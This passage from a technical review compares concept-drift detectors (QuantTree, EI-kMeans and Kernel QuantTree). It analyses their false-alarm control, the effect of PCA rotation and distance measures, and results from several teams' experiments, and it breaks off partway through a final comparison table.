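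With the simulated thresholds, the average false positive rate stayed below 5% whatever the number of features. It was lowest for total variation, which takes so few distinct values that the threshold often has to be stricter than necessary. The ordinary chi-square threshold gave higher rates, especially with the smaller samples. Boracchi and colleagues attribute this to having too few reference points per bin. But n/N was the same for both sample sizes, so the sampling error of the reference sample inflated the statistic equally. The coarseness of the statistic better explains why the rates were lower with the larger samples. With 32 bins, the statistic moves in steps of 1 when there are 64 current points and in steps of 0.25 when there are 256. When these steps are taken into account, the corrected chi-square distribution predicts false positive rates of about 6.4% and 5.8% for the ordinary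 threshold, both modestly above 5%.

Bootstrap thresholds gave false positive rates that varied more from one reference sample to another. Drawing artificial batches from the same points that defined the bins gives every bin exactly its target probability, so the simulation omits the sampling error of the bins and the threshold is too low. Reserving some reference points for the bootstrap leaves fewer to define the bins, and the threshold then depends on which points were reserved.

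Later experiments by Stucchi and colleagues give exact figures, with 500 reference samples and 5,000 batches without drift for each. For 32 bins and 64 current points, *Kernel QuantTree (Supplementary Material)* lists false alarm rates for QuantTree of 4.3% on normal data and between 4.3% and 5.0% on real data. A tree that chose its cuts by information gain and bootstrapped its threshold from part of the reference sample had a rate of about 7%. QuantTree's results are good but do not quite match the theorem, which predicts the same rate for every continuous distribution. The rate was 5.0% on the protein and El Niño datasets, and with so many batches the gap from 4.3% is not chance. Some assumption must fail slightly on those datasets, possibly because some repeated values remain.

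### Rotating the data before splitting

QuantTree always cuts perpendicular to a feature's axis, which works poorly on correlated data. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, so the points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. If the cloud shifts perpendicular to its length by one standard deviation in that direction (0.22), each feature moves by only 0.16, and the share of points on one side of a feature's median changes from 50% to 56%. With a cut along the length of the cloud, the share would change from 50% to 84%. Later cuts on the other feature recover some of this difference, but a tree with few bins can't follow a narrow diagonal closely.

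Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes to fit the reference points. The first new axis points in the direction in which the points vary most, and each later axis points in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Boracchi and colleagues applied PCA before building all their trees because they had found that it improved detection.

The rotation can affect false alarms. Stucchi and colleagues extended the theorem to cuts on any measurable function of the features, including the weighted sums that PCA produces, but only if the function is chosen without looking at the points that define the bins. PCA is normally fitted to those same points. Its last axis is the direction in which they happen to vary least, so new points will vary more along it. For 4,096 reference points with 128 uncorrelated features of variance 1, random-matrix theory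 predicts a variance of about 0.68 for the reference points along the last axis, while new points have a variance of 1. With ten features, the reference variance is about 0.90. *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes* also warns that PCA needs large windows for a stable estimate of the covariances that determine the axes.

In practice, the effect was small for up to 50 features. With 32 bins, rotation raised QuantTree's false positive rate from 4.3% to 4.5% on the credit-card data and from 5.0% to 5.2% on the El Niño data. Estimating the rotation from a separate part of the reference sample would restore the guarantee.

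The risk to power is larger. Stucchi and colleagues ran QuantTree with and without PCA, using 16 bins and 128 current points. The table shows the AUC for six of their comparisons:

| Data | Features | Change | Without PCA | With PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 9 | Artificial shift | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Credit cards | 28 | Artificial shift | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Electric motors | 48 | Artificial shift | 0.86 | 1.00 |
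| Insects, first temperature change | 33 | Real | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Insects, third | 33 | Real | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Insects, fifth | 33 | Real | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The insect data describe wing beats recorded at different temperatures. For the other two temperature changes, the AUC was at least 0.99 with or without PCA. PCA improved QuantTree's average rank among the ten methods only slightly, from 5.24 to 4.93. The large gains came from shifts that the researchers had added in random directions. When features are strongly correlated, a random shift usually has a component in some direction where the data barely vary, and rotation exposes it. A real change may affect only a few of the original features, which rotation mixes with all the others. The case for rotating by default is therefore weaker than the average rank suggests. If past examples of drift exist, it is better to build one tree with rotation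 and one without, and check which detects them.

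## Partitions built from distances: k-means clusters and Kernel QuantTree

A tree's flat cuts can split a cluster in half and put one half in the same bin as a neighbouring cluster. Two detectors instead choose several centres and assign each point to a bin by its distance from them. Equal-intensity k-means (EI-kMeans), by Liu and colleagues, applies the ordinary two-sample chi-square test to clusters of similar size. Kernel QuantTree, by Stucchi and colleagues, keeps QuantTree's simulated thresholds but replaces its cuts with balls.

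### Bins from k-means

The k-means algorithm starts with K provisional centres. It assigns every reference point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes centre. No round increases the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. Finding the smallest possible sum is NP-hard, as course material from Saylor Academy notes, so the algorithm may stop at a larger one, and the result depends on where the centres start.

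Each final centre defines a bin, called a Voronoi cell, which is the region closer to that centre than to any other. The boundary between two neighbouring cells is flat and lies halfway between their centres. The outermost cells extend to infinity, so every new point falls in a bin.

Ordinary k-means is not designed to equalise the number of points in each bin. Liu and colleagues show this by dividing 1,350 points, in three clusters of 150, 450 and 750, into nine bins. Equal bins would hold 150 points each, so the clusters should get one, three and five bins. Ordinary k-means split the smallest cluster, while EI-kMeans kept it in one bin.

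### EI-kMeans step by step

With 2,000 reference points and a minimum of 50 per bin, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set K to 2,000/50 = 40.
2. Find the most isolated reference point, the one farthest from its nearest neighbour. Group it with its closest neighbours to make 50 points, take their mean as the first centre, and remove them. Repeat until there are 40 centres.
3. Run k-means from these centres.
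4. Multiply the distances to each centre by a factor that is larger for clusters with more points, and reassign every point to the centre with the smallest rescaled distance. A parameter θ sets the strength of the effect. Try θ = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1.5.
5. Stop as soon as every bin holds at least 50 points.
6. If no θ achieves this, lower K by one and return to step 2.

The first attempt almost always fails, because with 2,000 points, 40 bins can each hold at least 50 only if each holds exactly 50. With 39 bins there are 50 points to spare, and with 30 bins there are 500. Step 6 restarts the clustering with one centre fewer instead of deleting a cluster, so the new clusters can lie elsewhere.

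Suppose the run has reached K = 30, where the average bin holds 66.7 points, and that k-means has left cluster A with 100 points and its neighbour B with 40. (These two counts are invented.) The factor for a cluster is

w = exp(θ · (count / average count − 1))

At θ = 0, every factor is 1 and the boundary lies halfway between the centres. At θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.28 for A and 0.82 for B, so the boundary lies where 1.28 times the distance to A equals 0.82 times the distance to B. This is 39% of the way from A to B, so some of A's points move to B. If every cluster now holds at least 50 points, the algorithm stops with 30 bins.

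Liu and colleagues define the ratio in the exponent in two ways. Their pseudocode divides each count by the expected count, as above, but their equation divides it by the total number of points. Only the pseudocode's version can even out the clusters. With the equation's version, A and B have ratios of 0.05 and 0.02, and even at θ = 1.5 the boundary would move only from 50% to 49% of the way.

The rescaling also changes the shape of the bins. The boundary between A and B becomes a sphere around A, with B's bin outside it. If there were no other centres, a point on the far side of A would belong to B if its distance beyond A were more than 1.8 times the distance between the two centres. Very far from the data, all the centres are about equally distant, so the one with the smallest factor gets every point. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' aim of making the bins compact. It does little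 harm when a new kind of input appears far from the reference data, because all of it lands in one bin and produces a large surplus there. But the detector cannot distinguish between remote points on opposite sides of the data.

Building the partition takes on the order of K²·N·log N steps in the worst case, because the greedy start takes K·N·log N steps and the algorithm may repeat it for every K from N/50 down to 2. With 2,000 points, K starts at 40 and the total is about 35 million steps, which is little work for a modern computer. But because the starting K grows with N, the worst case grows roughly as the cube of N, and ten times as many reference points could take about 1,300 times as long. Liu and colleagues suggest using a subsample for the greedy start. Starting from a smaller K would save more time and make the test better at detecting ordinary shifts. Testing a new batch requires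 computing only n·K distances.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms in *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection*. The first is that the rescaling can split one compact cluster into several bins. This splitting makes an alarm harder to interpret, but it also helps the test detect small shifts of a cluster.

Their second, more serious criticism is that large clusters can mask drift in small ones. In their experiments, the largest cluster is 15 times the size of the smallest. With two such clusters and 2,000 reference points, the smaller has 125 points, enough for two bins. If the smaller cluster disappears and its share of the data spreads evenly over the other bins, a test with 30 bins and 200 current points would raise an alarm a little under half the time. A cluster with fewer than 50 reference points could not have its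 own bin. Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate classifier for each cluster to recognise points that do not belong to it.

### Using the reference sample twice

Pearson's test assumes that the bins are fixed in advance. EI-kMeans draws its bins around the reference points, then counts the same points for the first row of the table, which could cause false alarms. The algorithm accepts a partition only if every bin holds at least 50 reference points. This favours partitions whose smallest bins happened to catch more reference points than their true probability would suggest. The current points play no part in choosing the partition, so their counts in those bins would tend to look low even without drift.

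Statisticians studied this problem long before drift detectors existed. Moore and Spruill (1975), in *Unified Large-Sample Theory of General Chi-Squared Statistics for Tests of Fit*, allowed the cells to depend on the data, but only as boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which excludes Voronoi cells. Pollard (1979), in *General Chi-square Goodness-of-fit Tests with Data-dependent Cells*, removed that restriction.

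The idea behind the result is simple. Suppose that as N grows, a data-dependent bin B_N settles down to a fixed region B. Let P(B) be the true probability of B and define its chance excess as

g(B) = (reference count in B − N·P(B)) / √N

The excesses in B_N and B differ only because of the thin slivers where the two regions don't coincide. If the slivers have total probability s and were fixed in advance, their contribution would have a standard deviation of at most √s, which shrinks to zero. But the slivers depend on the data, so even the largest excess over all possible slivers of that size must shrink to zero. This holds if the family of possible bin shapes is not too rich (a Donsker class). The statistic then has the same limiting distribution as it would with fixed bins.

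Pollard gives two examples of suitable families: regions bounded by at most a given number of flat cuts, and differences between ellipsoids. A k-means bin qualifies because it has at most K − 1 flat sides. The curved bins of EI-kMeans are bounded by a limited number of spheres, so they qualify by similar reasoning. Pollard's theorem concerns one sample and a model, but the argument extends to two samples because the bins are drawn without using the current points.

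EI-kMeans does not meet all the conditions. The theorem assumes that K stays fixed as N grows, but EI-kMeans starts from K = N/50. The bins must also converge, which they may not do if the data form one round cloud. Rotating the partition of a round cloud gives another that is equally good, so small irregularities in the reference sample determine which one k-means finds. Pollard shows that the theorem still holds if the bins converge to a random partition, as long as this partition is independent of the counts in the limit. That independence is doubtful when irregularities in the counts determine the rotation.

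Simulations suggest that the effect is usually small. Liu and colleagues used a round cloud of points with two normally distributed features. With 200 current points and a target false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 4.9% for 2,000 reference points and 5.0% to 5.2% for 3,000 to 5,000. Stucchi and colleagues ran EI-kMeans on 14 datasets with 4,096 reference points. The false positive rate was 4.8% to 5.0% on every dataset with 16 bins and 128 current points, and about 4.9% with 32 bins and 64 current points.

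In all these tests the reference sample was much larger than the current one, which limits the harm from double use. The reference sample accounts for a share n/(N + n) of the noise in the comparison. This share is at most 9% in the round-cloud tests and about 3% or less in those of Stucchi and colleagues. It was a third when Liu and colleagues ran two tests on particle-physics data with 2,000 reference and 1,000 current points. The false positive rates there were 6.3% and 9.1%. Double use may have raised these rates, but the evidence is weak. The rate varied greatly among the 50 reference samples, so the average of 9.1% has a standard error of more than one percentage point. QuantTree also had a rate of 6.7% on one of the two tests, even though its threshold allows for double use. On four tests with other data and 500 current points, where the share was a fifth, EI-kMeans had false positive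 rates between 4.1% and 4.7%.

Some of the low rates in the same experiments are also misleading. On data with four separate clusters, EI-kMeans had a false positive rate of only 2.3%. But QuantTree's rate also fell, to 2.7%, although its threshold should give the same rate for any continuous distribution. A likely explanation is that the program generated a fixed number of points from each cluster, which removes the random variation in cluster sizes. With 30 bins and four clusters, the statistic would then have 26 degrees of freedom instead of 29 and exceed its threshold 2.2% of the time. On a dataset of body-sensor readings, EI-kMeans's rate was zero, while QuantTree's averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 14.14%. Over 50 runs, that average and standard deviation fit one run with an alarm on every batch and 49 runs with none. The 250 batches in each run therefore can't have been drawn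 independently. Without this dataset, EI-kMeans's average rate on real data is 5.1% instead of 4.5%.

Splitting the reference sample avoids the problem. One part determines the bins, and the other supplies the counts in the first row of the table. Given the bins, both rows are then multinomial counts with the same probabilities when nothing has changed. Pollard notes that if the bins are independent of the counts, the statistic's limiting distribution is a mixture of identical chi-square distributions, which is that same chi-square distribution. The bins need not converge and can have any shape, so the search for them can be as extensive as one likes. A permutation test also becomes exact, because the held-out reference points and the current points are exchangeable.

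Splitting the reference sample reduces the test's power more when the current sample is larger. If 1,000 of the 2,000 reference points are used to draw the bins, the factor N·n/(N + n) in the noncentrality parameter λ falls by 8% with 200 current points and by 25% with 1,000. But double use also does more harm when the current sample is larger, so splitting is still worth considering in that case, because a false positive rate of 9% would be nearly twice the target.

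### Kernel QuantTree

Kernel QuantTree builds its bins one at a time, as QuantTree does, but it uses balls where QuantTree cuts off a tail of one feature. For each bin, it chooses a reference point as the centre and draws the smallest ball around it that contains the required number of the remaining reference points. The bin is this ball minus any part that belongs to an earlier bin. After K − 1 balls, everything left over forms the last bin.

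The 12 points from the QuantTree example, written as (x, y), show how this works. With four bins of three points each, ordinary distances and centres chosen by hand, the result is:

| Bin | Centre | Radius | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5) | 3.61 | (4, 5), (2, 3), (1, 7) |
| 2 | (5, 12) | 4.12 | (5, 12), (3, 10), (9, 11) |
| 3 | (11, 2) | 4.12 | (11, 2), (8, 4), (10, 6) |
| 4 | none | none | (6, 1), (7, 8), (12, 9) |

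A new point at (5, 8) lies inside both of the first two balls and goes to bin 1, which came first. A new point at (30, 30) goes to bin 4, the only unbounded bin. Bin 4 also includes the gaps between the balls, so points can move from a gap to somewhere far from all the balls without changing any bin's count.

### Choosing the centres and the distance

For each bin, Kernel QuantTree tries many of the remaining reference points as the centre (a random selection if there are too many) and keeps the one with the best score. One possible score is information gain. It treats the points inside and outside the ball as if each group were normally distributed and computes the entropy of each from its covariance matrix S:

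H = ½ · log((2πe)^d · det S)

Entropy is low when points are tightly packed. The gain is the entropy of all the remaining points minus the entropy of the two groups, each multiplied by its number of points. The best centre is therefore one whose ball contains a dense group or leaves the points outside it tightly packed. The method uses the normal entropy formula only to rank candidate centres, so the data need not be normally distributed.

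Information gain requires each ball to hold more points than the data has features, because otherwise the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. With 4,096 reference points and 32 equal bins, each ball holds 128 points, so information gain can't be computed for data with 128 or more features. The alternative score, the Gini index, needs no determinant. It measures how unequal the distances are from the candidate to the remaining points, and the algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest index to keep centres out of sparse regions. Stucchi and colleagues found that the two scores performed about equally well.

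The shape of the balls depends on how one measures distance. All three versions use the formula

D² = (x − c)ᵀ A (x − c)

where c is the centre and A is a d × d matrix. The Euclidean version sets A to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance and round balls.

The Mahalanobis version sets A to the inverse of the reference sample's covariance matrix, so a step of a given Euclidean length counts as longer in directions where the data vary less. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, the steps (1, 1), along the cloud, and (1, −1), across it, have the same Euclidean length, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 1.0 and 6.3. The balls become ellipsoids stretched along the cloud.

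One covariance matrix cannot describe several clusters with different shapes. The weighted Mahalanobis version therefore fits a mixture of four normal distributions to the reference sample and averages their inverse covariance matrices. Each matrix's weight depends on its distribution's share of the data and on how much of that distribution's density lies along the straight line from x to c. The distance between two points in the same cluster mostly follows that cluster's shape. Stucchi and colleagues intend this to keep a ball from spanning several clusters. With 50 features, computing one distance takes about 10,000 multiplications, while QuantTree makes a single comparison for each bin.

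None of the three versions needs the rotation that often helps QuantTree. Rotating the data by a matrix R changes the covariance matrix S to R S Rᵀ, and the rotations of the data and of S cancel in the formula for D². The determinants in the information gain also stay the same. The algorithm therefore chooses the same centres, every point stays in its bin, and the statistic does not change. Stucchi and colleagues prove this for rotations combined with shifts. For the Mahalanobis version, the same cancellation works for any invertible linear transformation, so the units of each feature do not matter. They do matter for the Euclidean version and for EI-kMeans, so the user has to put the features on a common scale first.

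### Where control of false alarms fails

Kernel QuantTree sorts points by their distance from a centre, which is a single continuous number, like the value of a feature. The extended theorem of Stucchi and colleagues therefore covers it. For the same N, n and K, Kernel QuantTree can use the thresholds simulated for QuantTree, whichever distance function it uses.

As with PCA, the guarantee no longer holds if the points that define the bins also influence the function that sorts them. In Kernel QuantTree they influence it in three ways: the centre is itself a reference point, the algorithm selects it by a score computed from the reference points, and the matrix A comes from the same points. Using a reference point as the centre makes almost no difference. A centre always lies in its own ball, so with 4,096 reference points and 16 bins the expected probability of the first bin is 255/4,096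 instead of 256/4,097.

Stucchi and colleagues measured the combined effect on normally distributed data with 4 to 128 features, using 16 bins, 128 current points and a target of 5%. These are the false positive rates for data with one cluster:

| Features | Euclidean, N = 4,096 | Mahalanobis, N = 4,096 | Mahalanobis, N = 16,384 | Weighted, N = 4,096 | Weighted, N = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
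| 4 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 4.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 16.5% | 5.3% | 77.7% | 5.5% |

The results for two and three clusters were nearly the same. The Euclidean version selects its centres by the same score but doesn't fit a matrix, and its rate stays just below 5% throughout. Selecting the centres is therefore harmless here, so the problem must come from fitting the matrix A.

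Like the axes that PCA produces, a covariance matrix fits the points it came from better than it fits new ones. With 128 features and 4,096 reference points, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 128 for the reference points but about 132 for new points from the same distribution. Balls sized to hold a sixteenth of the reference points therefore hold fewer than a sixteenth of the current ones, even without drift. The excluded points fall into later bins, especially the last, and this raises the test statistic as drift would. With 16,384 reference points, the average for new points is only 129.

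The extra squared distance is roughly proportional to d²/N, while the natural spread of squared distances grows only as √d. The discrepancy relative to that spread therefore grows as d^1.5/N, and λ grows as its square, d³/N². In the table, a false positive rate of 16.5% corresponds to a λ of about 3.7. Halving the number of features should cut λ to an eighth of that, which would add about one percentage point to the usual 4.8%. Quadrupling the number of reference points instead should cut it to a sixteenth, which would add about half a point. The measured rates of 5.8% and 5.3% agree with these predictions. By this estimate, doubling the number of features requires about 2.8 times as many reference points to keep the false positive rate the same.

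Larger batches make the problem worse, because λ also grows with the number of current points. With 64 features and 4,096 reference points, increasing the number of current points from 128 to 1,280 would raise the Mahalanobis version's false positive rate to around 16%.

Stucchi and colleagues attribute the failure of the weighted version to the difficulty of fitting a mixture of normal distributions in many dimensions. They argue that too small a reference sample gives poorly conditioned covariance matrices, in which the largest variance in any direction is many times the smallest. They report that the average condition number (the ratio of these two variances) was lower with the larger sample. With 128 features and one cluster, it fell from 344 to 307, a small change to account for a drop in the false positive rate from 77.7% to 5.5%. The condition number also predicts the false positive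 rate poorly across settings. It was 315 with 64 features and one cluster, where the rate was 5.8%, and 277 with 128 features and two clusters, where the rate was 76.6%. The mixture also cannot explain the Mahalanobis version's rate of 16.5%, because that version does not use one. Both failures are better explained by the fitting of the distance to the same points that set the bins. A mixture is more vulnerable because each of its four covariance matrices has 8,256 separate entries at 128 features and is estimated from only part of the sample.

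On real data, the weighted version can fail with fewer features. Its rate was 7.4% on electric-motor data with 48 features and 5.8% on particle data with 50, while the Mahalanobis version's rates were 5.0% and 4.9%. With 64 current points and 32 bins, the weighted version's rate on the motor data fell to 5.3%. This is consistent with the misfit acting like a small real drift, which is harder to detect with a smaller batch.

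Stucchi and colleagues recommend the plain Mahalanobis distance when the mixture's covariance matrices have large condition numbers, and otherwise a larger reference sample or fewer features. They reduced a dataset on animal swarms from 2,400 features to 32 before building the bins, and all three versions then had false positive rates of 4.5% or 4.6%. Splitting the reference sample would restore the guarantee here too, with one part used to estimate the matrix and the centres and the other to set the radii. A poorly fitted distance could then reduce power but not cause extra false alarms.

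## How the partitions compare in experiments

Two teams have compared these partitions on many datasets and reached opposite rankings. EI-kMeans missed the fewest changes in tests by Liu and colleagues, and QuantTree missed the most. In tests by Stucchi and colleagues, QuantTree detected most changes, while EI-kMeans did little better than guessing on half of the datasets. Each team's new method came first in its own tests, and Stucchi's team includes Boracchi, one of QuantTree's inventors. But most of the disagreement comes from the kinds of drift the teams created.

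### Changes in clusters and classes

Liu and colleagues began with six drifts in data with two features. For each, they generated 50 reference samples of 2,000 points, then tested 250 batches of 200 points with drift and 250 without. All the partitions in this table used a chi-square statistic with a target false positive rate of 5%. The figures are average Type II errors, the percentage of drifted batches that raised no alarm:

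| Drift | EI-kMeans | kdq-tree | k-means | QuantTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform data, one feature's range widens by 6% | 45.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| One cluster, mean moves by 0.3 | 40.8 | 43.7 | 58.3 | 61.3 |
| One cluster, variance rises by 0.2 | 80.5 | 76.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| One cluster, covariance rises by 0.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Two clusters, one moves by 0.4 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
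| Four clusters, one moves by 0.8 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 53.6 | 77.2 |
| Average | 58.5 | 59.4 | 66.0 | 70.8 |

The gap between EI-kMeans and the kdq-tree is about one standard error, so these tests don't show which is better. QuantTree does perform worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its partition ignoring clusters. The gap is widest with four clusters, which fits that explanation, but QuantTree was also 20 points behind when a single cluster moved, so ignoring clusters can't be the whole reason. About half of its cuts are along the feature that doesn't move, and they produce long strips in which the gains and losses cancel.

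The results varied a lot from one reference sample to the next. For the single moving cluster, EI-kMeans's error rate had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points over the 50 runs. With 250 batches per run, chance in the batches alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points. The remaining variation must come from the reference sample and the bins drawn around it, so two users with equally good reference samples could see error rates of 30% and 50%.

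None of these partitions was close to the best possible for that drift either. A three-by-three grid of equally probable cells would have missed the drift only about 28% of the time, according to the noncentral chi-square formula. EI-kMeans makes as many bins as its 50-point rule allows, and the extra bins mostly add noise.

In the tests on real data, Liu and colleagues created drift by changing which groups the points came from. Where the table gives two figures, they ran the test twice, swapping the reference and drifted distributions the second time.

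| Data | Features | What changed | EI-kMeans | kdq-tree | k-means | QuantTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 4 | Collisions that produce Higgs bosons or don't | 87.2, 74.0 | 78.6, 77.7 | 85.3, 92.7 | 80.0, 79.7 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | Particle signals or background events | 0, 0 | 25.9, 3.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Spoken Arabic digits | 26 | Sex of the people saying one digit of ten | 12.9, 12.1 | 16.8, 17.2 | 18.9, 4.3 | 66.7, 92.0 |
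| Body sensors | 3 | Shares of five people | 62.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Insects | 49 | Shares of five species | 12.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 | 77.3 |
| Average of the eight tests | | | 32.6 | 38.5 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

QuantTree's poor average comes almost entirely from the digits and the insects. In the insect test, each species made up 20% of the reference sample. In the drifted batches, two species fell to 14% and one rose to 32%. With one bin per species and 500 current points, λ would be about 41 and the test would almost never miss this change. QuantTree missed it 77% of the time because each of its bins is a tail of one or a few features and usually contains a mixture of species, so the losses of some species offset the gains of another.

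Some of the averages combine runs with very different results. Each run on the body-sensor data either detected every drifted batch or missed every one, so the 62% for EI-kMeans means that it missed them all in 31 of 50 runs. Without that dataset, the average miss rates are 28.4% for EI-kMeans, 33.4% for k-means, 35.8% for the kdq-tree and 56.5% for QuantTree. The kdq-tree's 25.9% on MiniBooNE has a standard deviation of 43.9 points, which is consistent with missing nearly every drifted batch in about a quarter of the runs and almost none in the others. The kdq-tree cuts each box at its midpoint, so a few extreme values in a reference sample can leave nearly all the points on one side.

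Some of EI-kMeans's power on the Higgs data also came from its higher false positive rate. In the test where that rate was 9.1%, it missed 74.0% of the drifted batches, the fewest of the four partitions. If the statistics were roughly normal and we set every threshold to give exactly 5% false positives, EI-kMeans would detect about 17% of the drifted batches in that test, compared with 20% for QuantTree and 25% for the kdq-tree. Ordinary k-means, by contrast, had a false positive rate that averaged only 2.4% on the real data, so the table understates how well its bins separate drifted batches from the rest.

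### Shifts in random directions

Stucchi and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots power against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, so a badly set threshold can't affect the AUC.

An AUC can look more impressive than the corresponding power. For example, EI-kMeans had an average power of about 42% in the two-dimensional tests. At a 5% false positive rate, a power of 42% would correspond to an AUC of 0.84 if the test statistic were normally distributed with the same spread whether or not there was drift.

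The team used 4,096 reference points, 16 bins and batches of 128 points, with 5,000 drifted batches in each of 500 runs. Every histogram method had the same number of bins, so bin count can't explain the differences between them. Their "particle" data is the MiniBooNE data on which EI-kMeans and QuantTree had both detected every change earlier. This time the AUC was 0.506 for EI-kMeans, 0.886 for QuantTree and 0.985 for weighted Kernel QuantTree.

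Batch size doesn't explain why EI-kMeans did so much worse in Stucchi and colleagues' experiments. For a given change, Liu and colleagues' larger samples made λ only about three times larger, which is too little to turn guessing into perfect detection. The type of drift also differed, as Liu and colleagues replaced signal events with background events, while Stucchi and colleagues moved all the points a short way in a random direction.

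They did the same with six other real datasets. They also tested two sets of four-feature Gaussian data, with changes of a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance, and five natural changes in the INSECTS data. These are averages of their AUCs for each kind of drift:

| Partition | Gaussian data (2 tests) | Random-direction shifts in real data (7) | Natural temperature changes (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI-kMeans | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
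| Kernel QuantTree, Euclidean | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| QuantTree | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| QuantTree after PCA | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kernel QuantTree, Mahalanobis | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Kernel QuantTree, weighted | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Density Tree | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Density Tree is the tree that chooses its cuts by information gain.

### What the distance measure explains

EI-kMeans and the Euclidean version of Kernel QuantTree both use Euclidean distance, and they did badly on the random shifts. The Mahalanobis version of Kernel QuantTree differs from the Euclidean one only in how it measures distance, so comparing the two shows the effect of the distance measure. Switching to Mahalanobis distance raised the AUC from 0.555 to 0.976 on the particle data and from 0.542 to 1.000 on the electric-motor data. The increase on the particle data is nearly nine tenths of the gap between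 EI-kMeans and the weighted version.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Fifty features, each with variance 1, are so strongly correlated that 99% of the total variance lies in ten directions. Those ten directions have a variance of 4.95 each, and the other forty have 0.0125 each. Every point then shifts by 0.5, spread equally over the 50 directions.

The shift is negligible in ordinary distance. The average squared distance from the old mean rises from 50 to 50.25, while individual points vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 22, so few points move to a different bin. Mahalanobis distance divides each direction's squared movement by its variance, so the forty narrow directions count for much more. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 50 to 66, with a standard deviation of about 10 before the shift, and this increase is obvious in a batch of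 128 points.

A random shift almost always has a component in these narrow directions. Detecting the replacement of one class of events with another mostly doesn't depend on them, because the classes can differ along the wide directions too. That explains how EI-kMeans could detect every class change in MiniBooNE but miss small shifts in the same data.

It also shows why the tests by Liu and colleagues could not reveal the weakness in two dimensions. Each of their Gaussian clusters started with uncorrelated features of equal variance, so ordinary and Mahalanobis distances are equivalent within a cluster.

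Some real faults resemble random-direction shifts. If one of two thermometers in the same room starts to read a degree too high, the pairs of readings move off the narrow diagonal where they used to lie, although each thermometer's own values still look normal. A changed unit or a bug in one column can have the same effect. When the population changes, however, correlated features usually move together, so the shift is mostly along the wide directions. The column of random shifts in the table therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of Mahalanobis distance for that kind of drift.

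The choice of distance only partly explains why EI-kMeans trailed, because Kernel QuantTree with the same ordinary distance had a higher AUC in all 14 tests. The shape of the bins is another likely cause. In a round cloud with many features, k-means cells meet near the middle and widen outwards, so a point that moves straight outwards stays in its cell. A point that starts inside one of Kernel QuantTree's balls and moves the same way eventually leaves the ball and is counted in a later bin.

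A single covariance matrix isn't always enough. On the credit-card data, the AUC was 0.602 with Euclidean distance, 0.780 with Mahalanobis distance, which uses one covariance matrix, and 1.000 with weighted Mahalanobis distance, which fits a mixture of four normal distributions.

### Natural changes in the insect data

The INSECTS data drifts naturally because insects fly differently in warmer or cooler air. The recordings cover six temperatures, and Stucchi and colleagues used the data from each one as the reference for the next.

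The gaps between partitions were much smaller here than for the random shifts. EI-kMeans had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.96, Euclidean Kernel QuantTree between 0.90 and 1.00, and the Mahalanobis version between 0.94 and 1.00. This fits the explanation from distances, because a temperature change moves the data along directions in which they already vary and so shows up in ordinary distance. But EI-kMeans still came last among the histogram methods in all five changes, so its low ranking doesn't depend on the artificial shifts alone. Its disadvantage grew with smaller batches. With 64 points and 32 bins, its average AUC fell to 0.80, against 0.96 for QuantTree and 0.98 for weighted Kernel QuantTree.

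QuantTree without PCA did very well, with AUCs of at least 0.98 for batches of 128 points. This contrasts with the earlier insect test, although both datasets describe flying insects recorded by a sensor. Temperature alters how every insect beats its wings, which shifts many features at once, so a cut on almost any of them will detect the change. A different mix of species does not change the insects themselves, and it alters each feature's distribution only slightly.

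Density Tree performed best on these data, with an AUC of at least 0.98 even with the smaller batches. It uses information gain to place cuts that leave tightly packed groups. Liu and colleagues argue that bins that follow the structure of the data in this way can help with natural drift. EI-kMeans also follows that structure, but it must find the groups using ordinary distance over all 33 features at once.

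### Independent comparisons

Since each team's method won its own contest, tests by outsiders are worth more than their number suggests. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared QuantTree and EI-kMeans on seven public datasets as baselines for a new detector. Windows held up to 500 points. In one experiment, 10% of the points in each drifted window were anomalies, such as network attacks. In the other, the drifted windows contained only normal points, but with more from the largest groups. The AUCs are averages over five random splits of the data:

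| Data | Features | Anomalies: QuantTree | Anomalies: EI-kMeans | Changed mix: QuantTree | Changed mix: EI-kMeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http (network traffic) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| KDD-smtp (network traffic) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mammography | 6 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pendigits (handwriting) | 16 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
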